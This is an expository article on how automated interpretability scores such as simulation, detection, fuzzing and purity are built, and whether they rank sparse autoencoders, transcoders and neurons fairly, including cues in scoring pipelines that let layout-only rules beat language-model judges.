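# Do automated interpretability scores compare decomposition methods fairly?

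## Decomposition methods and the case for comparing them by score

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which its layers rewrite until the model can predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent, and much of it begins by breaking an activation vector into parts that a person could name, such as "this text is in French" or "this word starts with S". A decomposition method does this by rewriting the activations as a set of separate units, each with its own activity on every token. Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2023, and they often argue for a new one by showing that its units score higher than those of an older one on automated tests judged by a language model or a simple classifier.

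### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The obvious units to start with are the network's own neurons, which in a language model are the units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

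The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if some interference between features is acceptable, and the interference causes little error when few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when features were absent 90% of the time.

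*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if n neurons respond to far more than n features, the average neuron must respond to more than one, so some neurons must be polysemantic. On this account, the meaningful units are directions across many neurons, and finding them takes a separate procedure.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular such procedure. It is a small network that learns to copy an activation vector x through a bottleneck. An encoder maps x to a longer vector h, with one entry for each unit, or latent, and a decoder maps h back to an approximation of x:

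$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of all latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width, and the average number active on a token is L0. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer model and found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary. Later dictionaries are much larger.

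A small example shows how the two terms affect the code. Take the activation x = (3, 4) and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with biases of −4.5, −4.5 and −0.05, and the decoder bias is zero. The dot products of x with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1.5, −0.5 and 4.95, and ReLU leaves h = (0, 0, 4.95). The decoder returns 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96), a squared error of 0.0025. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.495 and the total loss is 0.4975. The code (3, 4, 0) would reproduce x exactly, but its penalty is 0.7, so training favours the code with one active latent. The active latent's value is 4.95 rather than the 5 needed to reproduce x exactly, because the penalty grows with the size of the activation.

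### The methods under comparison

Neurons take the least compute of any decomposition because they need no training. There is nothing to reconstruct, and the network determines how many neurons there are. They serve mostly as a baseline in comparisons.

The SAE just described is the ReLU SAE, the original design. Its weakness is the shrinkage seen in the toy case. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that this shrinkage makes the reconstruction less accurate. Several later designs avoid the shrinkage by changing the rule for which latents stay active.

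A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the researcher can choose L0 directly. But every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to describe.

BatchTopK relaxes that rule by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so L0 averages k but can vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* that some tokens had only one active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed global threshold replaces the batch rule so that a latent's activity does not depend on which other texts are in the batch.

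A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, so determining whether a latent is active no longer distorts its activation value. Training penalises L0 instead of the summed activations. However, researchers cannot set L0 in advance and have to try different penalty strengths to reach the value they want.

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) choose a series of nested sizes and require the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct x on their own, the first $m_2$ to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors, plus a small term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Early latents have to carry general concepts because the smallest reconstruction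 can use only them.

Transcoders have the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives; a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where z holds the transcoder's latents. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed them to trace how one layer's latents feed the next. Two further SAE variants appear in benchmarks: the Gated SAE, which in its usual form is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, and P-annealing, which modifies the loss function.

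### Why there is no answer key

These methods are hard to rank because nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, and it is not even clear what would belong on one. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" and lean towards defining features as the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they call this definition slightly circular.

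*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes a further, mathematical difficulty: several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well, even when the dictionary is fixed. In the toy SAE above, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both give exactly (3, 4). Suppose the first direction means "red" and the second "triangle". The third latent then means "red triangle", and using it gives a lower sparsity penalty whether or not the model treats colour and shape separately. Bussmann and colleagues, in the Matryoshka work, call this feature composition, and they describe two related distortions that also lower the training loss. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation. In feature absorption, a latent for female names fails to activate on "Lily" because a narrower "Lily" latent activates instead.

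One way around this difficulty is to build data whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, so that an SAE's latents can be compared with them directly. But such data assume that features are directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) observes that the artificial features also have no meaning in words, so they cannot test any score that relies on written explanations. For real language models, researchers have only proxies. As a result, according to Chanin, the field advances by papers making a small change to an SAE and showing a gain on a proxy, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best.

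### What SAEBench measures

For years the standard proxy was reconstruction quality at a given sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled a broader suite of eight measures, which Chanin calls the de facto standard. It applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-annealing and Matryoshka with the BatchTopK rule), with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order.

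Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the model. The evaluator swaps the SAE's reconstruction in for the real activation and records the model's error at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 3, 3.7 and 10, the score is 0.9. Gao and colleagues warn that even a poor reconstruction can score well, because zeroing an activation does so much damage. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% when they inserted it into GPT-4, yet the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

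The suite measures interpretability with the autointerp score. A language model writes an explanation of a latent, and a language model then uses the explanation to predict which texts activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as a profession, a sentiment or a programming language. For each concept, the evaluator picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, trains a classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new examples. SAEBench uses k = 1, 2 and 5 on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A variant called sae-probes, added to the suite after publication, uses 113 datasets.

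The absorption measure looks for the "Lily" problem in a setting where the right answer is known, the first letter of a word. A classifier trained on the model's own activations supplies a direction p for, say, "starts with S". Sparse probing then identifies the main latents for that letter. On some words that the classifier gets right, the main latents account for less of the activation's component along p than is really there, and other latents make up the difference. The score on such a word is the share that these other, absorbing latents contribute:

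$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

with $a_i$ the activity of latent i and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If the absorbing latents contribute 3 and the main ones 1, absorption is 0.75. SAEBench averages over all words that the classifier gets right, counting the unaffected ones as zero, and reports one minus the average so that higher is better.

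For the remaining four measures, the evaluator intervenes on latents and observes what changes. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing related ones. The evaluator copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan and that it still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of the two success rates.

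Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier with a deliberate bias. In one case its training texts contain only male professors and female nurses, so it picks up gender along with profession. The evaluator sets to zero the latents most closely related to gender and measures the classifier's accuracy at telling professions apart on balanced data:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

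The three accuracies are those of the classifier after the removal, the classifier before it, and a classifier trained directly on profession. A score of 0.5 means the removal closed half the gap between the last two.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets with several classes. For each class, the evaluator removes the most relevant latents and measures how much the accuracy of every class's classifier drops. The score is the average drop for the class whose latents were removed minus the average drop for the other classes, so it is high when each class has its own latents.

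The unlearning measure tests whether an SAE helps remove dangerous knowledge. The evaluator finds latents that fire on a corpus of hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The result is the lowest accuracy on questions about hazardous biology among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%.

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one number, since any weighting would be arbitrary. Only some of the metrics are suitable for comparing SAEs with other methods. Autointerp and sparse probing require only units with activations, so researchers can apply both to neurons, transcoders and SAEs.

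### From a higher score to a better method

Researchers typically argue that a new method is better than an existing one because its units have a higher mean score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that learned features currently score above neurons on standard interpretability evaluations, and that transcoders score above SAEs.

Other kinds of evidence are less clear. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which was which, and found 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. Chance alone would often produce a gap of three in samples of that size, and they conclude only that the two are about equally interpretable. Comparisons of reconstruction at a given sparsity conflict. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the tests by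 Dunefsky and colleagues, but did strictly worse in another group's tests across six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. One possible confound, according to the review, is that researchers may tune the training recipe on their own method.

To get from "A has a higher mean score than B" to "A is the better method", one has to accept six further premises.

1. The score depends on what the explanation says. An autointerp score is evidence about a latent only if the judge needs the explanation to answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes stored test items in which the activating texts all have their peak on the ninth of 17 tokens, a pattern that could give the answer away. Sparse probing uses no explanation, so there this premise falls away.

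2. The gap between A and B exceeds the noise. Scores shift with the choice of texts, the model that writes the explanation and even its wording, all of which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varies in order to compare their influence with that of the SAE's architecture.

3. The same kind of unit is sampled from both methods. SAEBench computes autointerp scores on 1,000 latents that are not dead, meaning that they do fire. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. A mean over the living third describes something different from a mean over every neuron in a layer.

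4. Size and sparsity are matched. This is harder than it sounds for methods whose L0 nobody can set directly. Bussmann and colleagues, in the BatchTopK work, object that an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU SAEs ended up comparing dictionaries with significantly different sparsity.

5. The score exceeds what random parts obtain. If a dictionary of random directions, or an SAE trained on a network with random weights, scores nearly as high as A, then most of A's score reflects something other than what the network has learned.

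6. What the metric scores matters for use. A latent may be easy to describe and still be of no help in detecting a concept, editing a fact or explaining an output.

When one of these premises fails, the gap between A and B may be method-dependent, meaning that it arises from how well the metric fits each method rather than from interpretability. Collecting more samples reduces noise in the scores but does not remove a method-dependent gap.

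Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE of infinite width with exactly one active latent per token. It can hold a separate latent for every activation vector the model could produce, so its reconstruction is perfect and its L0 is as low as possible. No other SAE can beat it by the old standard of reconstruction at a given sparsity. Yet it explains nothing, because it only lists the activations. Gao and colleagues had made the same point a year earlier, calling such an autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

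Explanation-based scores can show a similar effect from the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues tested short token patterns as explanations for an SAE with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token. The latents were easy to explain on average because many fired on so much of the text that predicting their activity was trivial.

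## How an explanation of a latent is turned into a score

Autointerp scores began as a way to check explanations of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what a neuron in a smaller model responds to, then predict the neuron's activity from that description.

Most later scores are computed in the same way. Researchers record each unit's activation on every token of a large body of text. They show some of the texts that activate the unit to a language model, the explainer, which writes an explanation. They then build test items, which another language model, the judge, answers using only that explanation. The method's score is an average over a sample of its units.

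### Collecting activations and writing the explanation

Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that they ran the model on 50,000 texts and took the explainer's examples from the 20 that most activated the neuron being explained, because these led to better explanations than random examples did.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. Latents that never fired on this text could not be scored. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never fired. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, that fell to 5%.

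The explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was given 40 texts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed after the text. The choice of texts can change both the explanation and its score. One latent fires on "buffer", "buffet", "buff" and "Buffy". Its strongest activations are nearly all on "buffer", and when the explainer was given only those, it wrote about things that separate or protect. When it was given texts from across the whole range of activations, it also mentioned enthusiasts and the television character, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a second latent, the broader sample lowered the score. The top examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while random examples led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

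Across about 500 latents, these effects largely cancelled out. The median detection score was 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with broader samples. Using only top examples is still common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* shows the explainer the ten texts with the highest activations and describes this as standard.

### Simulation

In the original test the judge reads the explanation and a text, and predicts how active the unit is on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones â, pooled over all tokens t of all test texts s:

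$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose a single text has five tokens with true activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 2), and the judge predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both means are 2, so the deviations from the mean are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). The products of the paired deviations sum to 60, and the squared deviations sum to 48 and 80. The score is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

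The judge missed the weak activation on the last token, but this barely lowered the score. If it had predicted only that activation, with (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), the score would have been exactly 0. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation ignores overall scale. So simulation takes activation strength into account, but the strongest activations dominate the result.

The choice of test texts adds to that dominance. Most neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain no activity, so Bills and colleagues also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix strongly activating texts with random ones. Paulo and colleagues note that this mix introduces bias, and that researchers accept it because it reduces variance with little compute.

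The first results were poor. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, reports that the team explained all 307,200 neurons and found just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, most of them "not very interesting". In layer 10, the neurons' average top-and-random score was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions that were easier to explain, adjusting each one to raise its simulation score, and the average for these directions reached 0.718. This early comparison of neurons and directions by autointerp score was not neutral, because only the directions were optimised for the score.

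Correlation was itself a substitute for a more expensive test. In ablation scoring, the researcher replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, s(x), and measures how far the model's output moves:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here m(x) is the model's normal output, μ is the neuron's mean activation, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is averaged here over token positions. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and a score of 0 means they work no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for this test and mostly used correlation.

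In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether neurons fire on all and only the texts that their explanations describe, and whether the neurons affect the model's output accordingly. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Such errors occur partly because tests built around strong activations mainly measure recall, the share of a unit's activity that the explanation covers. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes most evaluations of neuron explanations for neglecting precision, or whether the texts that fit the explanation activate the neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", a judge can mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation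 if few of the test texts contain "stop" in other contexts.

### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further. Both methods use an explanation as a classifier that separates texts where the latent is active from texts where it is not. Most SAE latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting whether a latent is active captures most of its variance.

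In detection, the judge sees an explanation and five short texts in random order, and marks each text 1 if it fits the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. In one example from the prompt, the explanation is about American football positions, especially the tight end. A snippet about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should get a 1, and a snippet about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0.

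EleutherAI used 50 activating texts per latent, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts on which the latent was silent. Because the groups differ in size, the score is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active texts accepted} + \text{share of silent texts rejected}\big)$$

If the judge accepts 40 of the 50 active texts and wrongly accepts 5 of the 20 silent ones, the score is its balanced accuracy, (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775. A judge that accepted everything would be right on 50 of 70 texts, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Some work, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. When the judge answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

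Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In the football example, marks around "tight end" would be correct, and marks around "about" would not.

EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing marked the wrong parts of texts where the latent was active, so the judge had to work out where in the text the activity occurred. EleutherAI reported that fuzzing "utterly fails" on these mislabelled items. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, the negative items are instead texts where the latent is inactive, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes. A judge can often reject such a text by its topic without looking at the marks, and the marks can also reveal the answer. Two fuzzing scores may therefore come from tests that differ considerably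 in difficulty.

The main reason for detection and fuzzing was to make scoring cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that with Llama 3.1 70B as judge and 100 texts per latent, scoring 100,000 latents costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $18,700 if the judge predicts one token at a time and $3,600 if it predicts all tokens at once. The cheaper version requires the judge's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models did not offer. Yes-or-no questions are also easier than simulation, so smaller models can answer them reliably.

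To validate the scores that need less compute, Paulo and colleagues compared them with simulation on 800 explanations and with human ratings of 81. The raters chose among four options, ranging from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes which tokens are active. The comparison also included embedding scoring, which turns the explanation and the texts into vectors and uses their similarity as the classifier, and surprisal scoring, which measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text.

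| Score | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing agrees with people at least as closely as simulation does, and it takes far less compute, though the gap between 0.69 and 0.60 is small for 81 explanations. The comparison with simulation used latents from SAEs of one width on one model. It therefore supports using the scores that need less compute to rank latents within a dictionary, but it does not establish that fuzzing and simulation would rank two decomposition methods the same way.

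Random negatives don't solve the problem with "stop", because a random text that doesn't activate the latent seldom contains that word. EleutherAI proposed harder negatives, taken from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which many explanations were not specific enough to distinguish such latents, and they expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries get larger and latents more specific.

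### Purity and intervention scoring

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced a score that works in the opposite direction from detection. The judge rates texts for how clearly they express the explanation's concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The evaluator discards the texts rated 1, sorts the rest by the latent's activation, and computes average precision:

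$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when only texts above the j-th activation threshold count as positive. This is the purity score. Suppose three texts, from the highest activation to the lowest, are rated 2, 0 and 2. The first concept text appears at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, so purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. If the unrelated text came last, purity would be 1.

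Low purity is a sign that a latent responds strongly to several unrelated things, which simulation can miss. Puri and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using explanations from a model fine-tuned to do well on simulation. Average purity fell when they kept only the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores.

All the scores so far depend on what makes a latent fire. Some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads Gemma 2 9B to produce words about reputation, although its activating texts have no simple pattern and its detection score is 0.6. For such cases they devised intervention scoring:

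$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

For each prompt, the model writes one continuation with the latent amplified and one without. A language model then assigns a probability to the explanation given each continuation. If the log probability of "words about reputation" is −9 without amplification and −7 with it, that prompt contributes 2 to the intervention score. On Gemma 2 9B's layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a ranking based on fuzzing alone will tend to undervalue latents with high intervention scores.

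A strong enough intervention on any latent can make it look explainable by forcing the model to repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities.

FADE's causal measure, faithfulness, has no such control. It amplifies the unit by several factors, finds the largest share of continuations that express the concept, and compares it with the share when the unit is switched off. SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B averaged about 0.17 and neurons 0.01. But the evaluators multiplied each neuron's current activation, which may be near zero on random text, whereas they multiplied each SAE latent's highest activation in the dataset. Part of the gap could come from amplifying the latents more strongly.

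The scores differ in what they measure and in what they can miss:

| Score | What is judged | Role of activation strength | Usual test texts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Each token | Counts, apart from overall scale | Strongest activations plus random texts | Weak activations |
| Detection | Whole text | On or off only | Whole range or top only, plus random negatives | Which token is active |
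| Fuzzing | Marked tokens | On or off only | Same as detection | The context a common token needs |
| Purity | Whole text | Rank order only | Natural texts with high and low activations | Weak responses to other concepts |
| Intervention | Generated text | Set by the researcher | Continuations of activating prompts | What makes the latent fire |

### How the scores disagree about one latent

A constructed example shows how much these differences matter. Imagine a latent that fires on the word "Mercury", with activation 10 when it means the planet and 2 when it means the metal. It stays silent when the word refers to the singer Freddie Mercury. The test set has 20 texts of five tokens each: five about the planet, five about the metal and ten unrelated. An explainer shown only the top activations would write "the planet Mercury". One shown the whole range might write "the word 'Mercury'". With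 a judge that applies each explanation literally, and predicts 10 for every match in simulation, the scores are:

| Test | "the planet Mercury" | "the word 'Mercury'" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Detection, whole activation range | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Detection, top activations only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detection, whole range, Freddie Mercury texts as negatives | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Purity | 1.00 | 1.00 |

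The first explanation scores higher under simulation, while the second scores higher under ordinary detection. With harder negatives, the first scores higher under detection too. Purity is perfect in both columns because the planet texts all rank above the metal texts, which rank above everything else.

If a better decomposition method gave each meaning its own latent, with an accurate explanation for each, every test would give 1.00. The gain over the explanation "the planet Mercury" would be 0.25 by whole-range detection, 0.02 by simulation and zero by purity.

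Real latents show disagreements just as large. Paulo and colleagues describe one whose explanation is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with some further detail about tone. This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised marked verbs such as "is" as fitting, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any text contains such verbs. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses that contain query parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognise a marked address but could not predict which parts of it were active.

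Disagreement between scores can also change which method ranks higher. Puri and colleagues compared neurons in Gemma 2 2B with SAE latents from the same layer. Their clarity score measures whether a language model can use the explanation to write new texts that activate the unit. Neurons averaged 0.67 on clarity and SAE latents 0.57. SAE latents scored higher on purity, at 0.69 against 0.61 for neurons. Puri and colleagues suggest that SAE latents are often so specific that an approximate description fits the natural texts that activate them but is not precise enough to produce new ones.

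Other recent work also combines several scores. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses detection alongside the FADE measures, while *Circuit Insights* (2025) relies on FADE alone.

### The size of the explainer and the judge

Scores also depend on the two language models in the pipeline. Paulo and colleagues varied each in turn on SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and reported the median scores:

| Model | As explainer: fuzzing | As explainer: simulation | As judge: fuzzing | As judge: simulation |
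|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Replacing the 70B model with the 8B one in either role lowers the fuzzing score by 0.06, twice the published gap between two SAE widths on the same model (0.76 against 0.73). Beyond 70B, fuzzing scores stop improving, but simulation scores still improve with a stronger judge. Explanations written by a person scored no better than the models' on fuzzing (0.75) but clearly better on simulation (0.36). Fuzzing scores may therefore level off because the test is too easy for a more exact explanation to score higher.

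Purity is just as sensitive to the explainer. For the same kind of SAE latents, Puri and colleagues found an average purity of 0.35 when Llama 3.2 1B wrote the explanations, 0.66 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 with GPT-4o. The latents' activations did not change, so a purity score describes a latent together with its explanation. They also compared judges by how often their ratings matched GPT-4o's, which was on 72% of texts for Llama 3.2 3B and 89% for GPT-4o mini. Most models struggled most with the middle rating, "partly expressed", which the purity score leaves out.

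Researchers still tend to use small, cheap models as judges. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses Gemini Flash for all its scoring. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores for a sample of 500 GPT-2 latents average 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B, though the explanations may also differ between the two sets of runs. These judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the point at which a stronger judge stops raising scores may have moved.

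The last step, averaging over units, hides a wide spread. For the 131,000-latent SAE, the median fuzzing score is 0.76, and the middle half of the scores runs from 0.67 to 0.86. Comparing the SAE with neurons also requires a cut-off for when a neuron counts as active, because detection and fuzzing need units that are clearly on or off, and neurons often have some activity on most tokens. Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token. The median fuzzing score for neurons was 0.62 with a limit of 32 per token and 0.59 with a limit of 256. The SAE scores well above the neurons either way, but the size of its lead depends partly on the cut-off the researchers chose.

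## Whether the score depends on the explanation it judges

The code that builds an autointerp test selects texts, cuts each one at some point and marks some of the tokens. If it does this differently for activating and silent texts, a judge could answer correctly without using the explanation.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looked for such flaws by answering the test items with simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares pipeline settings, which cannot reveal a flaw that every setting shares.

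### Rules that ignore the explanation

An explanation-free rule uses only an item's layout: the positions of its tokens, which tokens carry marks, and which text each token comes from. Chen proposes comparing every judge with the best rule from a set chosen in advance, whose score is $S_G$. The judge's score counts as evidence about an explanation e only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_G$$

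where $\tilde e$ is an explanation that belongs to another latent. In words, the judge has to beat every rule when it has the right explanation and lose that advantage when it has the wrong one.

Chen applied such rules to Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, to fuzzing items built as in EleutherAI's current scoring library (delphi), to OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL neurons, and to SAEBench's detection items. All except the SAEBench items contain a cue that a rule can use.

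In Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs, the cue is the number of marks. In each activating text, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. In each silent text, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating text, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so the silent texts get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

Chen's count rule answers "yes" unless a text has exactly n marks. On 1,001 runs covering 500 random latents of a GPT-2 small SAE, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges on the same items. The rule rejects every non-activating text and wrongly rejects only the 6% or so of activating texts that have n marks. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.981 and the judges scored 0.794.

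The count rule needs n, which no judge receives, so Chen tried rules that need only the marks. Under one, the answer is "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in its run. Under another, the answer is "yes" if the marks form a single unbroken span, which a judge could check from one text. After finding these rules on the first 500 latents, Chen tested them unchanged on 500 new ones, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913 against the judges' 0.844. On the Gemma runs, the span rule scored below the judges, and the other rule's lead over them was within the margin of error.

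Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Running the public scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study gave the same marks as Chen's reconstruction on every item.

The location of the marks can also reveal which texts are activating. Neuronpedia's code resets its random seed before marking each silent text, so the marks fall in the same places every time and rarely on the central token. A rule that accepts a text if its central token has a mark scored 0.979. The current version of delphi always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a silent text, and only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that rejects every text with a mark on that token scores 0.978.

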